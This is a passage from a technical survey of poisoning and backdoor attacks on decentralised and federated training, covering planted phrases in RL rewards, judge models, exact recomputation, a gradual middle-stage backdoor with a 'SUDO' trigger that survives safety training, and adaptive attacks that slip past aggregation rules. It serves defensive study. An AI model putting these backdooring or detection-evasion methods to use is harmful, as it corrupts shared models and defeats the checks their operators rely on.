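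This check takes little compute, and it stopped the planted text and the planted import. It did not stop the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is among the model's 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It also can't stop the length attack, because the model itself generated those long answers.

A defence-aware attacker holds the same model and can look up the 50 permitted tokens at every position. The slogan failed because it was so improbable, but an attacker could look for a message that uses only permitted tokens, and 50 choices per position allow many such messages. Blagoev and colleagues did not try this attack.

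### A second model as judge

The other defence uses a separate language model to judge each answer, and it works even when the machines train different models. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, checks for errors and irrelevant material, writes a short critique and gives a yes-or-no verdict. A "no" sets the answer's reward to zero.

Blagoev and colleagues measured how often different judges accepted poisoned answers and correct solutions from the dataset.

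| Judge | Accepts planted text | Accepts false arithmetic | Accepts honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, with critique | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% |
| 14B, verdict only | 86% | 19.44% | 95% |
| 7B, with critique | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% |
| 32B, with critique | 37% | 1.23% | 96% |

The critique accounts for most of the difference. The largest judge was best at finding false sums, but it let through more than a third of the slogans, often without mentioning them in its critique. Blagoev and colleagues expect larger models to focus on the mathematics and ignore unrelated material.

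The 14B judge also rejects a quarter of honest solutions, which does more harm than losing them because GRPO then trains the model to avoid sound solutions. If the judge rejects one of three correct answers in a group of 12, that answer gets an advantage of −0.45, while the other two get +2.24. The honest solutions in this test came from the dataset, so the rejection rate may differ for answers written by the model.

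In training, the judge completely stopped the planted text and the planted import. The false arithmetic still spread until about round 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. The spread is surprising because the judge accepts only 1.54% of such answers, but the vertical division may explain it. An attacker who writes 96 answers per round would get one or two past the judge, and the only rewarded answer in a group has an advantage of +3.32. The honest models probably recovered because the judge also checks the honest machines' answers and penalises the false sum there.

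The judge did not stop the length attack either, because long answers can be correct and relevant throughout. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each type of task.

A machine can't save money by using the model it is training as the judge. When Blagoev and colleagues tried this, the models ended up answering "yes" to everything, because GRPO rewarded them for the answers they accepted but never for correctly rejecting one.

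None of the four attackers changed the kinds of answers they submitted in response to either defence. Blagoev and colleagues point out that an attacker could add text designed to manipulate the judge, but they did not test this. Research on model judges in other settings suggests that irrelevant features of a text can sway their verdicts.

### Recomputing an answer exactly

Both defences judge whether an answer looks wrong. If all machines hold the same model, a receiver can instead check whether the answer is exactly what the model would have written. A language model scores every possible next token, then picks one using those scores and random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed should therefore get the same answer, and an answer with an added slogan would not match. Blagoev and colleagues say this check could be a perfect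 defence in that setting, but they did not build it.

The protocol has to assign the seed for each answer. The length attacker generates 80 answers and submits the longest. If participants could choose their own seeds, this attacker could try 80 seeds and publish the longest answer, which would pass the check. With one assigned seed per answer, only one answer would pass, so exact recomputation could stop the one attack that got past both of the other defences.

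The practical obstacle is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Different graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in different orders, and the same GPU can change its order when it is handling more requests. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, which then changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked its most likely token.

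Software can remove much of this variation. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted deterministic methods. But Karvonen and colleagues note that these methods give identical results only when the hardware and software are the same, and volunteers own different GPUs.

### Settling a dispute between two machines

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, deal with both the rounding and the cost of checking. Their RepOps library makes different GPUs perform additions in the same order, so that honest machines get identical results. Their protocol then lets a client with little computing power give the same job to two providers and find out which one cheated if the results differ. It applies to training as well as to writing answers:

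1. During training, each provider saves the model at intervals and sends the referee a hash of each saved copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes at all.
2. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge. The providers rerun that interval and save copies more often, until the dispute comes down to a single training step.
3. The providers send hashes for every operation within that step, such as each matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first one on which they disagree.
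4. If the providers agree on the inputs but not on the result, the referee performs that one operation and sees who is wrong.

The referee uses about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With 20 saved copies at each level, the providers rerun less than 6% of the job. The client gets the correct result as long as one provider is honest. If both cheat in the same way, there is no dispute, and the client accepts a false result.

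Most of the overhead comes from doing the work twice and from adding numbers in a fixed order. The table shows how much longer computation takes with RepOps.

| Model and GPU | Extra time, writing answers | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B, on a T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1B, on an A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8B, on an A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (LoRA only) |

If two providers each take 67% longer, together they use 3.3 times as much computing time as one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof, which would not need a second provider, takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original run. RepOps has so far worked only on a single GPU per provider and in 32-bit precision, while large models usually run on many GPUs and in lower precision.

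### The checks in INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model with 32 billion parameters was trained by reinforcement learning. Anyone could contribute a GPU to generate answers. Trusted validators then checked the answers, using approximate checks to save computation, and only a trusted cluster updated the model.

The main check is *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). As the contributor's machine writes an answer, it records the largest of the model's internal values after every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The validator runs the finished answer through the model and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. This is up to 100 times faster than writing the answer, because the validator can process all the tokens at once. Making the record slows a contributor down by about 1%. Validators checked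 a random sample of the submissions, usually within a minute, and the network penalised and expelled any contributor who failed.

However, Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a check shows only that the text and the internal values match. A cheating contributor can write any text, run the correct model over it and submit the genuine values. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checked whether the tokens were plausible samples from the model. If a contributor used a cheaper model to write the answer, many tokens would have a probability near zero under the correct one. This check works against contributors trying to save money, but a six-token slogan in a 4,000-token answer would hardly change the overall distribution of probabilities. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar check of internal values, using 4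 bytes per token, to confirm that answers come from the current model. On its own, that check would presumably also accept text the model did not generate.

Other parts of INTELLECT-2 would get in the way of Blagoev and colleagues' attackers, although Jaghouar and colleagues had different reasons for including them. A formula assigned the questions, so that nobody could pick easy ones. This would also deprive the false-arithmetic attacker of the ability to choose questions that involve 2 + 2. The reward included a penalty for missing a requested length $l_{\text{target}}$:

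$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.0003\,\big|\,l_{\text{target}} - l\,\big|$$

An answer that ran 2,000 tokens over its target length would lose 0.6 of the one point given for a correct answer. This penalty should weaken the length attack, but the runs were too short for the model to learn to keep to its target precisely.

INTELLECT-2's choice of questions may have helped an attacker, though. GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group earns the same reward, so INTELLECT-2 discarded such groups, along with questions that were too easy or too hard for a smaller model. The model sometimes fails on the remaining questions, so a correct answer to one of them gets a high advantage.

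Karvonen and colleagues use a shared random seed to close most of the gap left by TOPLOC, without adding work for the contributor. Their verifier recomputes the model's scores, adds the random numbers generated from that seed, and measures how far the submitted token's score falls below the highest. More than 98% of tokens match exactly even when the arithmetic isn't identical, and the rest usually have only two or three plausible alternatives.

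The method combines the scores of many tokens, because a single token rarely gives enough evidence that a model is misconfigured. A verifier looking for a short planted phrase would need to watch for a few very large mismatches as well as the average. Karvonen and colleagues describe versions of the score that give such mismatches more weight, but they designed the method to detect altered models and software bugs, not poisoned answers.

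### What a correct computation can still contain

Recomputation can confirm that a machine ran the agreed program on the agreed inputs, but it does not detect poisoned inputs. If someone adds a false answer key to the shared set of questions, honest machines will reward answers that match it, and recomputation will confirm that they ran the program correctly. Recomputation also fails to catch LoRA updates trained on harmful examples that undo a model's safety training.

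An exact check can also approve poisoned answers when the model itself is poisoned. Once models on honest machines have learned to write "All hail to the thief", they generate it with the correct seed and arithmetic, so it passes. Recomputation therefore has to start in the first round. If the machines train different models, the verifier also needs a copy of each one.

### Models that anyone can help train

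Two projects in 2026 let strangers train the model itself, which gives an attacker more control than writing answers does.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens in a run that anyone with enough hardware could join. Participants trained full copies of the model and uploaded compressed updates, and a validator chose which updates to include in each round. The validator's scoring system, Gauntlet, applies an update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small batch of text. It also assigns each participant their own share of the data. If an update lowers the loss more on random text than on the participant's assigned text, it receives a negative score, which discourages participants from copying others' updates. The system also rescales the updates to prevent an unusually large one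 from dominating.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier Gauntlet run that trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters and combined the 15 best updates in each round. In simulations, participants scored higher if they trained on more data and lower if their model was out of sync with the shared one. These scores test for laziness and error, but a participant who trains properly on the assigned text and also adds a backdoor would probably still score well, because the validator's text is unlikely to contain the trigger.

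In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven consecutive stages instead of copying it. Each contributor's machine held one stage, received intermediate results from the stage before and passed its own results on through a coordinating program. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, most of them with consumer GPUs.

Agora's security depends mainly on controlling which machines can join. A central service checks that a new machine is running the unmodified software, then issues a signed credential that other machines can verify. The credential expires unless the service renews it, so the operators can shut out anyone they catch misbehaving. The operators also run the first and last stages, and the machines that average the weights across copies of a stage.

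After admission, the operators cannot directly see what a contributor's machine is doing. The averaging is a plain weighted mean, with each copy weighted by the number of examples its machine has processed. Blanchard and colleagues' proof that one participant can control a weighted sum therefore applies to anyone who gets modified software past the admission check. Such a participant might also be able to exaggerate how many examples it has processed.

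### A backdoor from the middle of a model

Contributors to Agora hold only middle stages, which never handle readable text. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that an attacker can plant a backdoor from a middle stage. They split a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and gave the attacker the second.

Before joint training begins, the attacker takes the public base model, trains only its own stage to comply with harmful requests that end in the word "SUDO", and records how the weights of that stage changed. During joint training on financial questions, it adds a tenth of this change every 25 steps, so the whole backdoor is in place after 250 steps. The model learned its financial task almost as well as it did without the attack.

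The model gave safe responses to 80% of harmful requests without the attack, and to 6% with the attack and the trigger. Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model to refuse harmful requests, but the trigger still worked more than 60% of the time. When the attacker had added the whole change at the start, the same safety training erased it. If a server repairs a model after the last round, as Ye and colleagues propose, the repair may therefore not remove a backdoor that an attacker added gradually.

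The attack would be harder in a system like Agora. Ersoy and colleagues' attacker was the only machine holding its stage. Agora averages many copies of each stage, which would dilute the backdoor. It also trained its model from scratch, so an attacker would have had no trained base model on which to prepare the change. Projects that fine-tune a public model with one machine per stage are more vulnerable.

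*SENTINEL* (2026) proposes a defence for models split in this way. Trusted machines between the stages monitor what passes through, without needing a copy of the model. The paper covers more than 75 attack set-ups and reports catching the attacks that would disrupt training most. Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor would be a harder test because it barely disrupted training.

In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) study machines that exchange small sets of added weights directly with their neighbours, without a server. A single attacker could make its neighbours' models refuse any prompt that contained a secret trigger, and this worked 48% to 63% of the time. The paper's defence, CHORUS, has each machine test how a neighbour's weights behave before merging them, using its own weights as the trusted reference. This cut the attack's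 success rate to at most 2.2%, within 0.6 percentage points of a defence given the exact list of malicious machines. The receiver does not need to know the trigger, but its own weights must be clean when the comparison starts.

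## Attackers that learn from the server's response

Researchers have mostly studied adaptive attackers on federated image classifiers, not on generators. Their numerical results don't carry over directly to diffusion models or GANs, but the methods mainly exploit the server's aggregation rule, which works the same way whatever the model produces. Some attackers plant backdoors, and others use untargeted attacks to make the classifier as inaccurate as possible on all inputs.

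### Hiding among honest updates

*A Little Is Enough*, published in 2019, introduced the idea of staying within the spread of honest updates. As Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, describe the attack, the malicious clients take the average $\bar h$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates they can see, weight by weight, and all send

$$m = \bar h + z\sigma .$$

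The attackers calculate $z$ from the numbers of honest and malicious clients. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious and the server takes the median of each weight. If 16 of the 40 honest values lie above the attackers' value, those 16 and the 10 malicious ones form a majority, and the median equals the attackers' value. On a bell curve, 40% of values lie more than a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean, so the attackers can use a $z$ of 0.25.

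The shift in each weight is small, but it applies to every weight at once and always in the same direction. It is also hard to detect by distance. In a model with a million weights that vary independently, a typical honest update lies about $1{,}000\sigma$ from the average, because $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$. The malicious update lies only $250\sigma$ away, so a rule that discards the most distant updates will discard honest ones first.

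*Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021) turned the attack into an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a harmful direction $\omega$ and looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which the server would still accept $\bar h + \gamma\omega$. An attacker who knows the server's rule can test candidates on a private copy before sending one, using the malicious clients' honest updates to approximate the other clients' updates. The defence-aware attacker in the five-client example found 1.39 this way.

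Later attacks refine the same search. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, by Zhao, Shi and colleagues, distinguishes rules that exclude suspicious updates from rules that only reduce their weight. For each type, the attacker submits updates near the point where the rule would exclude or down-weight them, and the small displacements accumulate over many rounds.

### Checking whether the backdoor got in

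An attacker who doesn't know the rule has to learn from the shared model. AdaSCP does this by reading one magnified weight. CHAMP, which McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, designed for classifiers, looks at the model's behaviour instead. In each round, the malicious client does the following:

1. It splits its own data into six parts and trains a small reference model on each. Three of these models learn the backdoor from different amounts of poisoned data, and three learn no backdoor.
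2. It shows all six models images that contain the trigger, and trains a simple classifier to tell the outputs of poisoned models from those of clean ones.
3. It shows the same images to the new shared model. The share of outputs that look poisoned, $v_t$, estimates how far the last malicious update got into the model.
4. It trains its next update on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{poison}} + \alpha_t L_{\text{distance}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \text{average of recent } v .$$

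The distance term keeps the update close to the previous shared model. If the recent values of $v$ average 0.2, the attacker gives camouflage a weight of 0.8. Once they average 0.9, the weight drops to 0.1 and the attacker concentrates on the backdoor.

A simpler attacker could measure how often the backdoor works in the shared model. McGaughey and colleagues tried this, and the resulting updates also got past the server. But the backdoor's success rate stayed low for some time afterwards, so the attacker kept putting effort into camouflage. The classifier in step 2 detects traces of the backdoor before they change the model's final answers.

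The tests used ten clients, one of them malicious, all taking part in every round with IID data. The table compares the attack success rates of CHAMP and an ordinary backdoor attack that poisons data without trying to avoid detection. Bulyan applies a trimmed mean to the updates that Multi-Krum selects, AlignIns filters updates by direction, and RLR scales down updates whose direction differs from the majority's.

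| Server's rule | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, CHAMP | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CHAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0% | 99% | 1% | 83% |
| Bulyan | 0% | 96% | 1% | 82% |
| AlignIns | 0% | 98% | 2% | 34% |
| RLR | 30% | 100% | 26% | 97% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 24% | 20% | 18% | 29% |
| Trimmed mean | 28% | 26% | 23% | 37% |
| RFA | 100% | 98% | 43% | 46% |
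| FoolsGold | 99% | 99% | 47% | 48% |
| Plain averaging | 99% | – | 51% | – |

McGaughey and colleagues report an average increase of 47.07% over the nine defences, meaning percentage points, since the table's averages rise from about 25% to 72%. Nearly all of the increase comes from five defences, against which CHAMP gained an average of 82 points. Against the other four, it gained only 2.5 points on average. Two of these, RFA and FoolsGold, had already let the ordinary attack through. The other two, the median and trimmed mean, stopped more of it and also held up best against CHAMP, perhaps because they treat each weight separately, which makes it harder for the attacker to tell what happened to its update.

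On CIFAR-10, CHAMP did better against Krum and Multi-Krum than the ordinary attack did against an undefended server. A rule that keeps few updates gives each accepted update more influence. The Multi-Krum server in these tests averaged three updates, so an accepted attacker had a third of the total weight instead of a tenth, while under Krum an accepted attacker had all of it.

McGaughey and colleagues tried three ways of measuring distance and generally reported the best one for each rule. This makes the attack look stronger, because an attacker who doesn't know the rule couldn't choose this way. On CIFAR-10, using Euclidean distance throughout would reduce the average gain from 43 points to 38, and using cosine similarity throughout would reduce it to less than 4. However, the use of IID data probably made the attack harder, because malicious updates would be easier to spot.

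### Attackers who cooperate and attackers who don't

CHAMP needs only one malicious client. Li, Ye and colleagues designed *3DFed* (2023) for an attacker who controls several and faces a server that checks updates in more than one way without revealing how. Clients that cooperate can pass such checks more easily. To submit the same malicious update $m$, for example, two clients can send $m+e$ and $m-e$, where $e$ is random noise. The noise makes the updates look different to a rule like FoolsGold, but cancels out when the server averages them. Clients can also share what they learn from 3DFed's indicator about which updates the server accepted.

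Some cooperating attackers adapt mainly to one another. In *SADBA*, by Feng, Lai and colleagues, the malicious clients share their backdoor losses and adjust their learning rates so that none falls behind. *SADBA* reports an average success rate 29.7% higher than that of earlier attacks, with fewer malicious clients.

Coordination has a cost, because the compromised devices must communicate during training and a firewall may notice. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, showed that untargeted attackers can do without it. Each one computes its honest update $h$ and then pushes against it:

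$$m = h - \mu \frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

If $\mu$ is larger than the length of $h$, the update points in the opposite direction to $h$. The attackers don't need to agree on a direction, because honest updates tend to point roughly the same way and each attacker opposes its own honest update.

The attackers need to know how large $\mu$ can be, which depends on how much honest updates differ. XFED estimates this from the shared models alone, assuming that, after enough rounds, two honest clients' models differ about as much as two successive shared models do. For each weight, the attacker takes the median of all past changes and adds four times their typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$. Unlike CHAMP, XFED never checks whether the server accepted its update.

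With 20% of clients malicious, the classifiers lost this much accuracy, in percentage points:

| Server's rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 76.5 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 28.4 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 53.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 |

Without an attack, accuracy was 93% to 96% on MNIST and 80% to 87% on CIFAR-10. Some defences did much worse than the median and Multi-Krum, which are years older.

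Only FLTrust kept the loss below 9 points on every dataset. The server trains on its own small trusted dataset and judges the clients' updates against the resulting update. Mouri and colleagues object that holding client data at the server violates the principle of federated learning. That objection is much weaker if the server can use public data, though public data may not resemble the clients'.

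### Learning a policy in advance

An attacker can also use reinforcement learning to plan its attack. It simulates the federation offline, with its own data in place of the honest clients', and tries different updates over many rounds. The reward is the final damage, so the attacker can learn to do a little less damage in one round in order to do more later. The learned policy's success depends on how closely the simulation matches the real federation, and the attacker has to guess the aggregation rule or train against several.

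Servers can learn in the same way. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2024) presents AdaAggRL, which roughly reconstructs each client's data from its model. The server compares this reconstruction with earlier ones from the same client and with one from the shared model. A learned policy then uses the similarities to set each client's weight in the average. AdaAggRL clearly outperformed earlier defences on four datasets.

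The paper also suggests an attack on AdaAggRL that optimises malicious updates while keeping the simulated data distribution stable from round to round. It leaves this attack to future work, so the results don't cover an attacker who knows the defence.

### Small shifts in millions of weights

Statisticians have found rules that avoid the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ in the median's worst-case error, where $d$ is the number of weights. The error bound for these rules depends only on $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of malicious clients. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most. If the variance in that direction exceeds a threshold $\xi$, the server removes or down-weights outliers along it and checks again.

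Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena found in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) that practical versions of these rules lose the advantage. Finding the direction exactly takes time proportional to $d^3$ for a model with $d$ weights, which is infeasible when there are millions of them. Servers therefore split each update into chunks of, for example, 1,000 weights and filter each chunk separately.

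Their attack, HIDRA, stays just below the threshold in every chunk. Suppose the malicious updates all lie at a distance $D$ from the honest average. Ignoring the variation among honest updates, they create a variance of $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)D^2$ and shift the average by $\epsilon D$. Setting the variance equal to $\xi$ gives

$$\text{shift per chunk} = \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon\,\xi}{1-\epsilon}},$$

or half of $\sqrt{\xi}$ when a fifth of the clients are malicious. The shifts in different chunks are at right angles to one another, so $K$ equal shifts add up to $\sqrt{K}$ times one of them. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the experiments had 1.7 million weights, or 1,700 chunks, which makes the total about 41 times the shift in one chunk. For a diffusion model with 50 million weights, the factor would be about 224.

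With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, HIDRA reduced accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7%. It lowered accuracy by 70 points on Fashion-MNIST and 62 on CIFAR-10, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5. The filter didn't remove any of the malicious updates. These attackers knew the rule, the threshold and every honest update. When they saw only their own clients' updates, accuracy fell by 86, 65 and 26 points on the three datasets, respectively. A smaller share of attackers was sometimes enough. With 5% malicious clients, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST still fell by more than 70%.

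Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational obstacle is fundamental, but it may matter less in a small federation. They mention approximate methods that take time proportional to $n^2 d$, where $n$ is the number of updates and $d$ is the number of weights. For five hospitals and 50 million weights, that is about a billion operations, which a laptop can handle, so the server wouldn't need chunks. But five updates reveal very little about how honest updates vary in 50 million dimensions, and without knowing that, the server can't set a meaningful threshold.

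### How many clients an attacker can control

All these experiments gave the attacker between 5% and 20% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, argue that this is unrealistic for large systems. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of them would take 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion at $25 each. The researchers put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device's software.

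Such attackers are also seldom selected. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, about one round in 200 will include an attacker. If 0.1% are malicious, about one round in 20 will.

With these shares, untargeted attacks did little damage even under plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning reduced it to 82.9%. Model poisoning did more damage to a classifier of shopping data, reducing its accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one point. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients. Accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5% with norm clipping. They conclude that defences requiring little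 computation are enough and that complicated ones may not be worth the extra resources.

Mouri and colleagues reply that malware could infect many phones and that XFED's attackers would need no central control. In their simulation of 50,000 clients, with 500 taking part in each round, XFED still caused a 68-point drop under FLAME. But a fifth of the 50,000 clients were malicious, which would mean infecting 10,000 phones. A large attack is easier to hide when the malicious clients don't need to communicate, but the attacker still has to compromise the devices.

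A more serious limitation is that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, and backdoors can need far fewer malicious clients. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports that in a word-prediction test with 80,000 participants, eight malicious ones (0.01%) were enough for the backdoor to work half the time.

A text generator trained on millions of phones resembles the production systems that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider. Attackers' phones would rarely be selected for training, which would also give planted behaviour time to fade. *A3FL* attributes such fading partly to attackers choosing triggers without considering how the shared model will change.

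Most of the federated image generators that researchers have attacked are very different from this. In a group of five hospitals, each is 20% of the clients and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider model poisoning unlikely there, because hospitals and banks are bound by contract and maintain their software professionally. An outsider would have to break in and stay undetected. But the data thief in Gan and colleagues' scenario already belongs to the group, and has a motive that an outside saboteur may lack. Projects that let strangers help train a language model can't rely on contracts or managed software. Agora had 330 contributor machines, so each was 0.3% of the total, or 30 times the realistic limit for phones.

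### What changes for a generator

A generator usually has more weights than the classifiers in these tests, which gives an attacker more ways to manipulate an update. Sharing only LoRA updates limits this because clients send far fewer values. For the Llama model in the Safe-FedLLM tests, an error that grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values sent, would be about 50 times smaller with LoRA updates than with full ones.

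Large updates are riskier for the attacker because they can make the generator collapse, as the diffusion model did when FoolsGold accepted a fivefold update. Collapse suits a saboteur, but a client trying to hide images or a backdoor needs the generator to keep working. That client already has a reason to keep its updates moderate, so a limit on their size may not hinder it much.

The server also has fewer checks available for a generative model than for a classifier. *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences for classifiers into those that compare updates with one another, those that measure each model's accuracy or loss, and those that check whether its predictions are confident. The paper's attacker treats all three as constraints. It first trains a model to give wrong answers, then trains a second model to imitate the first while keeping the loss low and the predictions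 confident, and finally adjusts the second model's distance from the honest ones. An unconditional image generator predicts no classes, so the server cannot use the accuracy and confidence checks, and the attacker has little more than the distance constraint to satisfy.

PoiSAFL also exploits servers that don't wait for slow clients. Clients of these servers train from different versions of the shared model, so honest updates differ more from one another. The same would presumably happen in a federation of generators.

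Attackers might get feedback more easily from a generator than from a classifier. CHAMP needs six reference models to detect a faint backdoor in a classifier's outputs. With a generator, a client that has planted an image can enter the trigger in each new shared model and compare the output with the original, pixel by pixel. The server has the same model but can't run this test without knowing the trigger.

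### What a fair test requires

A fair test of a defence needs an attacker who knows the defence's rule, but many published defences assume an attacker who doesn't. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies clients that alternate between honest and malicious rounds to gain trust, which is more realistic than constant attack. The server has at least two clients that it knows are honest, and it uses them as a reference. It reduces all the updates to the two directions in which they vary most, then looks for clusters. The attackers don't know any of this. An attacker who did could keep the malicious change out of those two directions, and the clustering would miss it.

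Knowing the aggregation rule helps an attacker only if it optimises against that rule. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), the attacker adds the rule's conditions to an optimisation problem and searches for the most harmful update that meets them, even when clients' updates must also satisfy a privacy protocol. Tests with general-purpose attacks can understate the danger. Under the trimmed mean on MNIST, XFED caused a 15-point drop, while an older attack tailored to that rule caused a 21-point drop.

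The test also has to run for as long as real training would. On CIFAR-10, with a one-pixel trigger and Euclidean distance, CHAMP's success rate against Multi-Krum was 7% halfway through training and 63% at the end. Against RLR, with a nine-pixel trigger, it rose from 12% to 97%. Both rules would have looked robust if the test had stopped halfway. Some results are also erratic enough to need repeated runs. When McGaughey and colleagues used Huber loss, a distance less sensitive to outliers, and enlarged the trigger from 9 to 25 pixels, success against RLR fell from 75% to 3%, although larger triggers normally work better.

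A defence can always become more robust by learning less from its clients, so comparisons need to use defences whose models are equally good when there is no attack. With 1,000 clients, non-IID CIFAR-10 data and no attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues got 86.6% accuracy from plain averaging, 86.2% from Multi-Krum and 46.9% from Krum. Krum's accuracy was so low without an attack that its resistance to one means little.

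Shared benchmarks make such comparisons easier. *BackFed* (2025) tests backdoors on image and language models under the same conditions. It finds that recent defences fail in ways their original tests missed, especially with realistic client participation and adaptive triggers, and identifies conditions in which older ones are still enough. *BackDFL* (2026) extends this testing to federations without a server.

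To compare defences for a federated diffusion model fairly, researchers could first tune each one to the same FID without an attack. They would then give the attacker each defence's rule and settings and every shared model, and let the attack run until the model's release. For several shares of malicious clients, they would report the final FID and how many planted images the model reproduced recognisably. Gan and colleagues' long run against Multi-Krum comes closest, although their attacker didn't know the rule.

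## Defences that limit what any participant can change

A filter has to tell malicious updates from honest ones, and an adaptive attacker tries to make them look alike. Other defences limit how much any client, honest or malicious, can change the model, without trying to identify the attacker.

### Clipping every update and adding noise

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, describe the standard method. The server clips every update $\Delta_k$ to a length of at most $S$, adds the updates together, adds Gaussian noise and divides by the number of clients $m$:

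$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_k \text{clip}(\Delta_k, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 S^2)\Big)$$

No client can move the sum by more than $S$, and the noise hides a movement of that size. Suppose a model has a single weight, $S$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 2. One client can shift the sum by at most 1, but the noise typically shifts it by 2, so almost any result could also have occurred without that client.

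Client-level differential privacy makes this precise. Let $M(D)$ be the model that comes out of training on the clients' data $D$, and let $D'$ be the same data with one client's share changed. Training is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D') \in E] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D) \in E] + \delta .$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, one client can barely change the odds of any outcome, with $\delta$ as a small allowance for exceptions. $E$ can describe any property of the finished model, such as "produces this patient's scan when given this trigger". The definition is usually read as a guarantee that nobody can learn much about a client's data from the model. The same inequality also limits what a malicious client can do to the model.

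Client-level differential privacy covers a client's entire dataset (*Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging*, 2026). The weaker example-level version covers single images, so its guarantee weakens when a client has a thousand poisoned images. In the example-level version, clients also do the clipping and add the noise themselves, so Xie and colleagues have to assume that malicious clients follow the training procedure and falsify only their data.

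### Why the guarantee survives an attacker who adapts

A malicious client sees a new model in every round and can use it to plan its next update. The guarantee still holds, because the server applies the limit to every update it receives and draws the noise afterwards. An attacker who knows the rule, the limit and every past model still can't predict the next noise.

Each round uses up some of the protection, and composition theorems show how much. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) describes an adversary who tries to find out whether one person's data was used. In every round, the adversary chooses the databases, the question and the private method of answering it, and can base each choice on all the earlier answers. This is a thought experiment for measuring the total leakage, as *On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition* (2022) explains, and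 it gives the adversary more freedom than any real client has.

Even against this adversary, the privacy losses at most add up, so a hundred rounds with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 each total no more than 10. *Advanced Composition* (Smith, 2025) shows that if a small $\delta$ is acceptable, the total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds roughly double it. According to *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022), the server can also choose each round's $\epsilon$ based on earlier results, as long as a stopping rule ends the process before the total passes a fixed limit.

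### What the bound allows

If $k$ clients are malicious, the factor $e^{\epsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\epsilon}$. The table is for an outcome that would have a probability of 0.001 without the attackers, and it omits $\delta$.

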